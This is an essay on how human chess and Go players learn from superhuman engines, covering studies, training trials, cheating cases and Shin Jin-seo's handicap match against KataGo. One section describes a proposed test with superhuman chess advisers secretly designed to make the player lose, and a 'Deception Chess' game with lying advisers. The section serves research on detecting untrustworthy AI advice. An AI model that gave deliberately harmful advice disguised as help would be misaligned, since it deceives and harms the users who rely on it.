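Suppose a layer produced only two numbers. After one move, the preferred line gives (3, 1) and the inferior line gives (1, 3). After two moves, they give (4, 2) and (2, 5). On the direction (1, 0), the preferred line scores 3 and 4 and the inferior line scores 1 and 2, so this direction could be the concept. The direction (0, 1) fails because the inferior line scores higher on it both times.

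Each direction has thousands of entries, so many directions would satisfy the conditions. The researchers therefore added inferior lines that branch off at later moves, and chose the direction with the smallest sum of absolute values, |v₁| + |v₂| + …. Minimizing this sum tends to set most entries to zero, which keeps irrelevant information out of the concept. A direction of all zeros would also satisfy the conditions as written, so the researchers must have excluded it, perhaps by requiring a minimum difference in score.

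The researchers first checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the directions ranked new positions correctly 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for concepts from Stockfish. When the researchers strengthened a theme's direction inside the network, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, so the directions do affect the program's moves.

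### Selecting concepts that are new and teachable

Most of the directions were useless for teaching, some because they represented familiar ideas and others because they applied to only a single position. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.

The researchers then tested whether another program could learn each concept. The student was a version of AlphaZero from partway through its training that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. It learned to imitate the finished program on some of the examples and was tested on the rest. The student improved much more with this training than with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of the concept's examples, students reached a level that would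 have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

To test for novelty, the researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. In the nineteenth layer, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human positions 7,857. They then tried to reconstruct each concept from each set of directions, and kept it only if AlphaZero's set gave the better reconstruction no matter how many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

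A concept can pass the novelty test even if people already know it. Grandmasters might understand an idea but rarely get to play it. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, so they should fit those games better than human ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, because any description in words will resemble ideas that players already have.

For each surviving concept, the researchers looked for positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line scored higher on the concept than an inferior line at every step. They turned these positions into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are attacking Black's king, and most players would capture a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which is slow but the only way to keep White's advantage.

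### Four grandmasters before and after training

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and main lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept, and they counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. They published the scores without names to protect the players' privacy.

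| Grandmaster | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, scored the same on three and did worse on two. The researchers had divided the puzzles between the two tests at random, so the later ones could have been easier only by chance.

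Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32 for their counts of eight gains, two losses and a total gain of 11 puzzles. At 0.32, the gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

The grandmasters called the moves "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens the shelter of Black's king. In one line, White can then sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is not on h6.

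After studying the lines, the grandmaster explained that the pawn on h6 spoils one of Black's plans and gives White a target for a pawn advance. This explanation comes close to reconstructing the evaluation because it names a feature the evaluation depends on. The researchers could have tested it by putting the pawn back and asking for a new evaluation, but they did not. The grandmaster's score on puzzles about the concept rose from none of four to two of four.

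Learning failed on another concept, playing for space and activity while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed a quiet queen move that was part of the plan. In the later test, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because Black could answer with a rook move that seemed to keep the extra material. AlphaZero treated the rook as misplaced there and kept advancing.

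Even the researchers have trouble putting the concepts into words. They describe the concept involving the bishop move as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, and they admit that it may not be clear what its examples have in common. So the grandmasters may have learned to apply an idea that neither they nor the researchers could define.

The experiment had no control group. After seeing a dozen surprising moves from AlphaZero, a grandmaster might simply look harder for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely with players who constantly search for unusual ideas. They could have tested this by having other grandmasters study AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, as they did with the student program.

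In the final test, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose a different one, so their scores may understate how many of the ideas they could find. The researchers suggest that the players still gave more weight to familiar strategies. Nobody retested the grandmasters weeks later or compared their tournament games, so the experiment can't show whether the ideas lasted.

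Despite these limits, the experiment provides evidence that the Go records lack. The grandmasters found the engine's move more often than before in the final positions, which were new and came with no engine line to recall. Memory of moves can't explain that improvement, although a general habit of looking for unusual moves could.

### Practice with help on demand

The four grandmasters had to choose a move before they saw AlphaZero's, but a player training at home can look up the engine's move first. *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, a 2025 study by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, tested how such access affects learning.

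The participants were 216 chess club members with at least a year of training, and about half were 18 or younger (Glessmer 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*). They trained at home for 12 weeks alongside their usual coaching and could earn a basic payment of $10 and bonuses of up to $150. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of two versions of a training platform (project website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*).

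In both versions, players faced an engine set to their own level. When a position contained an important opportunity, the platform alerted them without revealing the move. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed and explained the one they had missed. One group could also press a button at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

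Players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an account by one of the researchers. The account doesn't convert these percentages to chess ratings, so the comparison between the groups is more informative than either number. Players with the button did better during training but worse in tests without help. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the gap remained when the researchers retested the players weeks after training ended.

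Players who had a button for requesting tips used it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times per game in the last, or once every three to four moves. They knew that this was bad for them. One remarked that using the button wouldn't win games against humans later. When the researchers asked what kind of training they would want in future, the largest share of these players, 40%, chose no tips at all.

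The researchers suggest that players with the button improved less because they did not work out difficult moves themselves and because they practised less, completing 24% fewer training games. Many said that using the button made training feel less rewarding. If learning were proportional to the number of games, completing 24% fewer would have reduced a gain of 64% to about 49%. The players with the button gained only 30%, so they must also have learned less from each game.

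Most of the harm came from requests for help in positions that the player found difficult but could have solved. Help with trivial or very hard positions made little difference. This finding is less certain than the overall result because the researchers randomly assigned who had the button, but the players chose when to press it.

Both groups in the trial learned more than club members who had no access to the platform, as Glessmer notes, although those members were not part of the random assignment. The trial doesn't show that engine help is bad for learning, but players learned less when they could get the answer before trying to find it. In *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish "attention signals", which warn that a decision is important, from "action signals", which recommend a move. The usual engine display gives action signals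 from the start.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to professionals. Stronger club players relied on the button too much, as weaker ones did, so skill alone may not protect professionals. But players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial lost less from having the button, and professionals spend far more time on the game than any club player. The trial also gave players help during games, whereas professionals mostly use engines before and after games.

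Which games players analyze may also matter. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform. Players were much more likely to ask for engine feedback after a success than after a failure. Feedback on failures improved their later performance, but feedback on successes made it worse. A player who reviews a loss presumably finds more mistakes to correct. The players chose which games to analyze, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide.

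Trials in other subjects give mixed results. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) describes two five-week experiments with 387 physics students. When students could request AI feedback on demand, high achievers improved by 0.38 standard deviations. When the system was compulsory, its hints raised low achievers' results by 0.67 standard deviations, but high achievers made no significant gains and became worse at directing their own learning. Help on demand can therefore benefit high achievers. The chess button may have been more harmful because it gave the complete answer.

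*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) supports that explanation. In its experiments, an AI system gave people complete answers on request. After brief use, they performed worse on their own and gave up more readily. The study leaves open whether these effects grow or fade with long-term daily use, which is how professional players use engines.

### Whether people keep a strategy that a machine found

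If people learn a strategy from a machine, they should be able to pass it on to others who never see the machine. Levin Brinkmann's group first tested this in the 2022 study *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, in which participants solved planning problems in chains and learned from those before them. An algorithm's solutions helped the people directly after it, but the benefit soon disappeared down the chain. The group suggested that people dropped the solutions because of their own biases.

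A later experiment gave a more encouraging result. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, had 1,155 people make ten moves through networks in which each link added or subtracted points. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 points reached links worth 400 points each:

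3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

People dislike early losses and rarely found this strategy. A program discovered it in under five minutes of training on 1,000 networks.

The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. Half the groups contained only people. In the other half, the first generation had five people and three trained programs, and all later generations were human. From the second generation on, participants saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, copied them, and solved networks for the next generation to watch. They were not told whether the player was a person or a program.

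In nine of the 15 mixed groups, people in every generation learned the strategy. In the other six, it reached the generation after the programs but later died out. Only one of the 600 participants in the all-human groups discovered it, and four others learned it from that person.

Participants never saw the same network twice, so they must have learned a general strategy rather than a list of moves. In the mixed groups, about 30% to 50% of each generation also wrote that one should accept losses, although nobody had explained this to them. This is some evidence that participants could explain the strategy as well as use it.

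When choosing whom to learn from, 86.7% of participants picked the highest scorer of the five players they were shown, which probably helped the strategy survive. The researchers conclude that a machine's discovery can last among people if it is hard for them to find, easy for them to learn and visibly better than what they already do. In pilot experiments, people found the simplest strategies without a machine and could not learn strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves.

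These conditions may help explain why Go professionals improved mainly in the opening. A new corner sequence is short, and the engine's win rate shows its advantage. A good decision in the middle game can depend on stones all over the board, which makes it harder to learn and to pass on. However, the experiment's rule, "accept losses first", is far simpler than anything in professional Go, and its programs disappeared after one generation, whereas players can consult their engines every day.

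### Advice that players cannot check

In the training studies, the machine's answers were good, so participants never needed to reject them. A player who judges independently should also be able to notice bad advice. To measure this, experimenters need to offer both good and bad advice and record how often people accept each. If an explanation raised acceptance of good moves from 60% to 80% and of bad moves from 30% to 50%, it would have made people more trusting but no better at telling good moves from bad ones.

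*Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) reports the main experiment on explained chess moves, a three-day trial with 68 online participants who knew the rules of chess but were not experts. The researchers excluded eight participants for missing a day or winning every game. Participants played nine short games a day against Stockfish. The first three and the last three measured their skill, and in the middle three some groups received suggested moves with reasons. The reasons led to a significant improvement in play. Because the suggestions were meant to help, the trial could not show whether a convincing reason would also have led players to accept a bad move.

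Evidence from outside chess is mixed. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) reviews earlier experiments, some of which found that explanations from AI systems improved people's decisions, while others found that people relied on them even when the explanations were wrong. In the paper's own study of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, even novices did not follow an AI adviser blindly.

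People can also be too sceptical of advice. In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul offered high-quality advice to chess players at tournaments in Lebanon. Weaker players had the most to gain, so the advice should have narrowed the gap with stronger players. But players strongly preferred to stick with their own first idea, so the researchers found little evidence that the gap narrowed. The grandmasters who noted AlphaZero's move and then played something else may also have been sticking with their first idea.

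Experiments with hostile advisers test whether a player can tell good advice from bad when both come from a stronger adviser. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes building superhuman chess programs that give advice and may secretly be designed to make the player lose. People could then practise on chess before they have to rely on advice from AI systems that are more capable than they are in general.

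The proposal also points out a difficulty in interpreting such games. A player in a nearly lost position should follow the adviser even if it is probably hostile, because there is little left to lose. For example, suppose a player has a 30% chance of winning alone, 90% with honest advice and 5% with hostile advice. If p is the probability that the adviser is honest, following every suggestion is worthwhile when

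0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) > 0.30

which means that p must be above about 29%. If the player's chance of winning alone is 50%, p must be above about 53%. A player who accepts good advice in a bad position may therefore be gambling and not judging the move. To detect this, the paper suggests keeping track of how players rate their own chances and comparing that with whether they change their moves after hearing the advice.

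Members of the online forum LessWrong tried a version with human advisers, which they called Deception Chess. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets advice from several players stronger still. Some advisers are lying, and the weak player doesn't know which. The advisers can give reasons for the moves they recommend, so the player has to choose between arguments that are too deep to check fully.

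*Deception Chess* analyzes the first game, in which a player called Alex A faced the program Komodo 12 with one honest adviser and two deceptive ones. Someone outside the game had assigned the roles at random. The organizers had trouble finding suitable players because the experiment works only if the weak player, the opponent and the advisers clearly differ in strength.

A single game can't show how well people detect lies in chess, because an ordinary blunder by either player may decide it. A stronger test would have the same weak player play many games alone, many with one adviser known to be honest, and many with the mixed group. Every suggested move could then be graded with an engine to measure how often the player accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones.

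## What professionals say about verdicts they cannot explain

Professional Go players say they adopt engine moves that they can't fully explain. Some describe the engine as a teacher, and others as an answer key that has left them little to discover. These accounts are good evidence of how professionals study and what they value, but weaker evidence of how much they understand, because a player can easily mistake recognizing a move for understanding it.

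### How professionals study

Michelle Kim interviewed several South Korean professionals for *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, which MIT Technology Review published in February 2026. Griffin's article carries the same interviews. Shin Jin-seo opens KataGo every morning. The program marks its first-choice move with a blue spot, and he rearranges the stones on the screen to work out why the spot is there. Before a match he spends most of his waking hours doing this, which he compares to an ascetic practice.

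Players usually start reviewing a finished game with the win-rate graph, which plots the engine's evaluation of every position. Suppose the win rate drops from 56% to 39% when Black plays move 67. The player goes back one move, looks at the engine's choice, follows its continuation and tries other replies until they find a reason for the drop.

As with any explanation sought after the verdict, a player may stop at the first plausible reason. The graph also draws attention to sudden drops. Ten two-point mistakes lose more in total than the 17-point mistake at move 67, but they are much harder to see.

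Professionals also use engines as practice opponents, but to different extents. 장 (2026) reports in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* that players used to rest or look through game records on the day before a game, but now practise against engines until shortly before it starts. Shin, by contrast, rarely plays full games against an engine because its rhythm is unlike a human opponent's. He mainly uses it to do hours of analysis in minutes, according to Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4*, an article about his book *My Go Journey*. Studies that compare players with and without engines therefore average over quite different ways of using them.

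### Moves without reasons

Kim Chae-young, one of the top women professionals in Go, had to abandon what she knew when engines arrived, because the intuition she had built over the years "turned out to be wrong". She told MIT Technology Review that the engine seems to think "in a higher dimension". She said that learning from it is less about reasoning through each move than about developing a gut feeling.

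Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, says top players can reproduce engine moves but haven't deduced the general principles behind them. One possible reason, according to a reader's comment on an essay by Karlsson, is that slight changes in the surrounding stones can change the best move, so a single recommendation hardly shows where else the move would work. The reader thinks players learn more from the sequences the engine displays. Nicholas Tomlin, a computer scientist who has studied the Go concepts encoded in AlphaGo Zero, suspects that players have learned only a small part of what they could.

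Players can judge positions just as well without being able to state a principle. Before 2016, professionals held the principle that invading a corner early was a bad exchange, and engines showed that it was often wrong. A player whose hunches are right in new positions judges better than one who can recite a false rule. Kim Chae-young explains how she acquired her new intuition, but only a test on changed positions could show whether it is right.

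Players can overstate or understate their understanding. They may overstate it because an engine's move often looks obvious once they have seen it. A teacher at an online Go school found an extreme case among amateurs who had secretly used engines in practice games. In interviews, the students said they had kept control of their play and that the engine had helped them express their own ideas. The teacher concluded that they had mostly stopped thinking for themselves.

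Players may have knowledge that they don't trust enough to use. In the experiment with AlphaZero's chess concepts, grandmasters sometimes wrote the program's move in their notes and then chose another. If asked only whether they understood the concept, they might have said no.

A top professional gains little by admitting that they don't understand an engine's moves, so such an admission is fairly credible. A claim to understand them is harder to accept without a test, especially from a player with a reputation for copying engines. Shin has such a reputation, and his nickname, "Shintelligence", refers to how closely his moves resemble an engine's.

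### An answer key or a teacher

After losing to AlphaGo in 2016, Lee Sedol said the match had made him realize he must study Go more, according to Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*. He retired three years later. He has since said that he learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art. In The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he asks what purpose professionals serve in a game with a predetermined answer. He complains that Go is now mostly about how closely a player studies AI.

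Lee's objection is about the purpose of playing, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence that professionals play better openings. He acknowledges that AlphaGo found moves that convention would have kept humans from considering. In *8 years later*, a post on Google's blog, Lee (2024) also wrote that students can learn far more by studying games played by AI. Google has an interest in publishing such remarks, but a player can consistently believe that engines make people stronger and make the game less worth playing.

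Fan Hui, the European champion, lost five private games to AlphaGo months before Lee's match and said they made him see the game "completely differently". His world ranking then rose sharply, according to a Wired report cited by Scientific American, although one player's rise could have other causes.

Lee sounded more positive at AI World 2026, a conference that a financial newspaper and South Korea's science ministry held in Seoul in September. He said that he and Shin Jin-seo were as far apart as heaven and earth, and that he would now need handicap stones to play Shin. He attributed the gap to the enormous progress of AI. But Lee is 43 and retired from professional play in 2019, so age and lack of practice must explain part of it.

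Lee also roughly estimated how much professionals understand. If an engine proposes ten moves, he said, a player who understands about three of them can be among the top-ranked. This is a retired player's guess, but even while arguing for studying with engines, he assumed that very strong professionals do not understand most of the engines' moves.

He and his fellow speaker Kim Deok-jin, who heads an IT research institute, argued that studying engines eventually makes people more original. According to Lee, years of study have improved players' understanding so much that they have begun to play a distinctly human Go again. To check this, a researcher would need to find sound moves that professionals rarely played before 2016 and that engines don't recommend. Minkyu Shin's group came closest, finding that novelty had risen even among moves that were not KataGo's first choice, but many of those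 could have been its second or third choice.

Shin Jin-seo calls the engine "a friend, a teacher, and a rival to surpass". In his book he warns that players who follow only the engine's blue spots will limit their study, and he recommends imagining and calculating moves beyond them. He repeated the point in July 2026, the day after a match against KataGo, when he told an interviewer that an engine is something to understand and not to imitate (김, 2026, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*). Yet he told MIT Technology Review that his game has changed a lot because he has to follow the engine's directions "to some extent".

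The two statements are consistent if Shin accepts an engine's verdict first and looks for the reason afterwards. That is a reasonable way to learn from a stronger player, but it gives him little practice in judging whether the verdict is right.

Shin also thinks engines have raised the standard for a brilliant move, or *myosu*. In his view, a true *myosu* must surpass the engine's calculations, so a blue spot is only the correct move. Go Magic gives an example from Shin's game against Ke Jie at the 2023 Asian Games. Shin let Ke capture five stones so that he could play back into the space they left and kill a much larger white group. He recalls that even the AI had not predicted the move that set this up, and that the win-rate graph swung entirely to Black once he played it.

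This shows that Shin found an important move that the display had missed, but he may not have seen further than an engine could. A longer search might have found the same move, since engines are slow to examine moves that look strange at first.

Players also disagree about whether personal style has survived. Shin says that styles have become subtler and that the all-out attacking of the past has disappeared. Early in a game, several moves are often nearly equal in value, so a player can still choose by preference without losing much. Professionals could therefore play mostly the same corner sequences and still differ in how much risk they take afterwards. Kim's article also reports that players rely on their own judgment in the middle game, where there are too many possibilities to memorize.

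### What chess players say

Chess players have complained about memorizing engine moves for longer than Go players have, because opening preparation can cover much more of a chess game. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, said in 2020 that elite players sometimes play half a game or even a whole game from memory, following preparation that is really their computer's. Magnus Carlsen supports Chess960 for much the same reason.

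Kramnik's remark is about who did the thinking, and it doesn't imply that players have become weaker. A grandmaster may remember 20 good moves and be able to explain most of them. The danger comes when the opponent leaves the prepared line and the player doesn't know why the position was good.

Dommaraju Gukesh's coach, Vishnu Prasanna, took a different approach. He kept Gukesh away from engines until he was about as strong as a grandmaster, so that he would learn to calculate and trust his own evaluations. Gukesh became a grandmaster at 12 and world champion at 18. His career shows that a player can reach grandmaster strength without studying with an engine, even today. It doesn't show that this method works better than the usual one, since such an exceptional player might have succeeded either way.

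The method resembles the one that worked better in the trial with club players, who learned more when they had to choose a move before seeing the engine's. But Gukesh put off using engines for years, while the players in the trial only had to wait until they had moved. Most professionals could adopt the shorter delay, which would only take extra time.

### Access to strong training

Superhuman engines have made strong training available to anyone with a computer, including players who used to have trouble getting it. Nam says that Go players traditionally trained under top male players, and that women found it difficult to enter the circles where the most competitive practice took place.

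In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo. In 2024 Kim Chae-young won the Korean Go League's postseason playoffs as the only woman in the event.

She says engines also changed how she sees her opponents. The top men used to seem invincible to her, but when she analyzed their games she found that they made mistakes too. An engine can have this effect even if the player cannot explain its evaluations, because the player only needs to see how much each move loses. Seeing this might help anyone who overestimates stronger opponents and gives up too early against them.

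Two successful players are weak evidence that engines helped women in general. In *Article*, a computer-chess forum thread about Kim's report (Matovic, 2026), Uri Blass points out that chess shows no similar narrowing of the gap between men and women. Graham Laight suggests that Go was harder for women to enter because students often lived in a master's house. If so, engines should help most where the old system kept people out, which would fit the finding that early chess computers helped players more in countries with few chess events. A researcher could test this idea by comparing how the quality of women's and men's moves changed after 2017.

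Sources also disagree about whether engines have narrowed the overall gap between professionals. Kim writes that they have, by helping everyone perfect their openings, while Lee says differences in how well players use AI have widened it. Blass gives another reason to doubt that the gap has narrowed, which is that top players may also have better memories and so learn more opening moves in the same time.

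The opening records support Kim, since Sukwoong Choi's group found that weak players cut their losses by at least as large a percentage as strong players did. Suppose a strong player used to lose 2.0 win-rate points per opening move and a weaker one 3.0. If the strong player cuts that loss by 45% and the weaker one by 49%, they now lose 1.1 and 1.5, and the gap between them shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4.

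Lee could still be right about the rest of the game. When both players make few mistakes in the opening, the result depends more on what they do afterward. If the stronger player has learned the reasons for the engine's moves and the weaker player has learned only the moves, the difference should appear in that later play.

### Watching games with the evaluation on the screen

Spectators now see engine verdicts too. Chess broadcasts show an evaluation bar that changes with every move, and Go broadcasts show a win rate. Viewers can learn within seconds that a world champion has made a mistake, often before either player notices.

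An engine's evaluation can depend on moves that a human would not consider. In the sixth game of the 2018 world chess championship, a computer found a forced win for Fabiano Caruana against Carlsen. It began with a quiet bishop move and required Caruana to put his knight on a square where it looked trapped. He missed it, and the game was drawn. Garry Kasparov joked that officials would have asked for metal detectors if Caruana had found it. A commentator who reads only the evaluation bar would report that Caruana had thrown away a win, although hardly any human could have won the position.

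The numbers can also mislead for the opposite reason. Shin says he has come back to win when the engine gave him a 5% chance, and has lost to such comebacks himself. A player given a 95% chance of winning still has to find many good moves under time pressure. Commentators can explain how hard those moves are to find, which the win-rate bar doesn't show.

People still prefer to watch games between humans. The commentator Park Jeong-sang says games between engines are too complex for fans to follow and too flawless to be exciting. Shin likewise believes his games can have a human story, which an engine's games can't. An engine's evaluation helps viewers see when a game turns, but they still need someone to explain why.

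### Telling learned moves from copied ones

A single move is weak evidence in a cheating dispute, because a professional could have copied it from an engine during the game or learned it from one beforehand. Investigators must therefore look at many moves, compare the game with the player's other games, or find evidence away from the board.

Even a good statistical test will accuse many honest players if cheating is rare. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 games involve cheating, and that a test flags 80% of these but only 1% of honest games. It flags four games with cheating and about ten without, so the chance that a flagged game involved cheating is

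4 / (4 + 10) = 29%

If honest players then learn so many engine moves that the test flags 3% of their games, it flags about 30 honest games along with the same four dishonest ones, and the chance that a flagged game involved cheating falls to 12%. Because players train with engines every day, playing like an engine is weaker evidence of cheating than it used to be.

In 2020, Kim Eun-ji, a 13-year-old professional, confessed to using an engine in an online game, and the Korea Baduk Association suspended her for a year. Her unusually accurate moves were suspicious, but her confession settled the matter. The case did not show how reliably the same statistics could be used to identify a cheater who denied it, or how often an honest player having a very good day would be wrongly suspected because of them.

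In December 2022 Li Xuanhao beat Shin Jin-seo in the semifinal of the Chunlan Cup, a major international tournament. Yang Dingxin, another leading Chinese professional, publicly accused Li of cheating and challenged him to 20 games in a room without electronic signals. The Chinese Weiqi Association found no evidence that Li had cheated and suspended Yang for six months.

Li was 27 and had recently become much stronger, which is unusual at that age. Intensive study with an engine would explain both his improvement and any similarity between his moves and an engine's. Nobody has shown that he received help during a game. The investigation could not rule it out, but no investigation of a player's past games could.

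In September 2022 the 19-year-old American grandmaster Hans Niemann beat Magnus Carlsen at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis, and Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day. Niemann admitted to cheating in online games at 12 and 16 but denied ever cheating in person. Carlsen later accused him of cheating more, and more recently, than he had admitted. Chess.com reported that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games.

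Kenneth Regan, whose method rates players by their moves, found no sign of cheating in Niemann's in-person games. Chess.com also said it had no conclusive evidence that he had cheated in person. The international chess federation, FIDE, later fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason but cleared him of the more serious charges. Niemann sued Carlsen and Chess.com for $100 million, and the parties settled in 2023.

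Carlsen said he was suspicious partly because Niemann did not seem tense or fully focused in critical positions. Niemann said he had happened to look at the opening that same day. A player remembering good moves can look as relaxed as one receiving them, so Carlsen could not tell preparation from cheating by Niemann's manner.

Some commentators also thought Niemann explained his moves poorly in interviews during the tournament. Many honest professionals would also explain some of their moves poorly, so a poor explanation is not a reliable sign of cheating. Kim Chae-young describes learning from an engine as acquiring a gut feeling, and Lee Sedol thinks a top player may understand only three engine moves in ten.

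## Games against engines and cases where people caught their errors

The best human Go player can beat a superhuman engine in a slow match if he starts with two handicap stones, as Shin Jin-seo did in July 2026. On even terms, people have beaten such engines only when the engine badly misjudged a position. Lee Sedol led AlphaGo into such a misjudgment without help in 2016, but another program discovered the most damaging weakness known in today's Go engines.

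### Two stones against KataGo

The match marked ten years since Lee's games against AlphaGo. Shin chose the handicap himself. He said that beating an engine on even terms was impossible, three stones would probably favor him, and two were worth trying (이, 2026, *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*). 羊城晚报 reports that in practice he had never beaten an engine with two stones and had a chance only with three.

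Shin had five hours for each of the three games, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, ran on four consumer graphics cards and could not search while Shin was thinking.

The two stones gave Shin an extra move at the start, and White received only half a point of komi instead of the usual 7.5. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts Shin's resulting lead at about 17 points. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom the game designer Frank Lantz interviewed a month later, puts it at 18 to 18.5.

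Two stones is a very large lead between equal players. Yonhap reported that the engine put Shin's chance of winning at 99% at the start of the third game. Yet professionals usually lose to engines with this handicap. Morse says that the Chinese engine FineArt wins about 90% of its casual online games against them when it gives two stones. The 99% figure applies only if both sides play at the engine's level, and a human loses a little of the lead on move after move.

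### How Shin lost one game and won two

In the first game, KataGo's second move (the third of the game) was an unusual approach to a corner from three spaces away. Shin said afterwards that it had undone all his preparation and that he had wanted to ask for a restart. According to Morse, Shin suspected that KataGo had stopped playing the best moves and was trying to exploit him, so he played too cautiously.

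He had hoped to enter the middle game about 13 points ahead, which he thought would be enough to last until the endgame. He made no clear mistake in the opening, but his lead shrank. His push on move 90 was slightly wrong, and KataGo's reply forced him to try to kill a white group in the center. He failed, then lost a large group of his own in the lower left and resigned.

For the second game, Shin chose the "flying dagger", one of the longest and most complicated joseki. It fills much of the board early, which leaves the stronger player less room to catch up. The plan worked, but KataGo attacked in the middle game, and Shin thought for a while that he would lose. He found the right response and won by 4.5 points after almost five hours and nearly 300 moves. Although he had a two-stone handicap, he was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to 천 (2026), *'인류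 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

In the third game, again with two stones, Shin avoided big fights. He attacked on move 80 to build a framework from the top of the board into the center, then turned it into territory. He told 김 that he had felt sure of winning before move 100 because the outlines of the territories were unlikely to change much. He won by 11.5 points in 221 moves, 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*.

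The table uses Morse's higher estimate of the handicap to show how much of his lead Shin gave back.

| Game | Result with two stones | Lead at the start | Final margin | Points given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost by resignation | 18.5 | – | More than 18.5 |
| 2 | Won | 18.5 | 4.5 | 14 |
| 3 | Won | 18.5 | 11.5 | 7 |

Shin made about 110 moves in the third game, so he lost only about 0.06 points per move relative to KataGo. Morse could not find a move he would call a mistake.

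### How large the remaining gap is

Seven points is roughly the value of komi. Taken literally, the third game would mean that Shin could play KataGo almost evenly if he moved first and gave no komi. Morse points this out but doesn't believe it. Neither does Shin, who told 김 that games on even terms are still too hard and that a human can barely hold out in them.

A player who is far ahead can give up points for safety. Suppose Shin is 15 points ahead and has two options. A complicated line keeps the whole lead if he reads it correctly, but he will misread it and lose the game 20% of the time. A simple line reduces the lead to 12 points but loses the game only 3% of the time. He should choose the simple line, even though it counts as a three-point loss. In an even game, KataGo could steer towards complications that he could not avoid without falling behind.

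Live in the Future compares the points Shin gave back in the three games and concludes that the gap depends on style, since he gave back many when he fought and few when he didn't. This is plausible, but three games are too few to establish it. The second game also included a serious fight that Shin survived, which Morse says no human had done before against KataGo.

The result itself is more informative. A player with a 10% chance in each game, like the typical professional who takes two stones from FineArt, would win at least two games out of three only about 3% of the time. So Shin's chance in each game under the match conditions was probably much higher than 10%, but two wins in three games are compatible with a true chance anywhere from about 10% to 99%.

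The conditions also favored Shin, who had five hours, whereas professionals playing FineArt get one minute a move. The 20 seconds given to KataGo limited its play, because people who ran the program at home with longer searches sometimes found different moves from the ones it played in the match.

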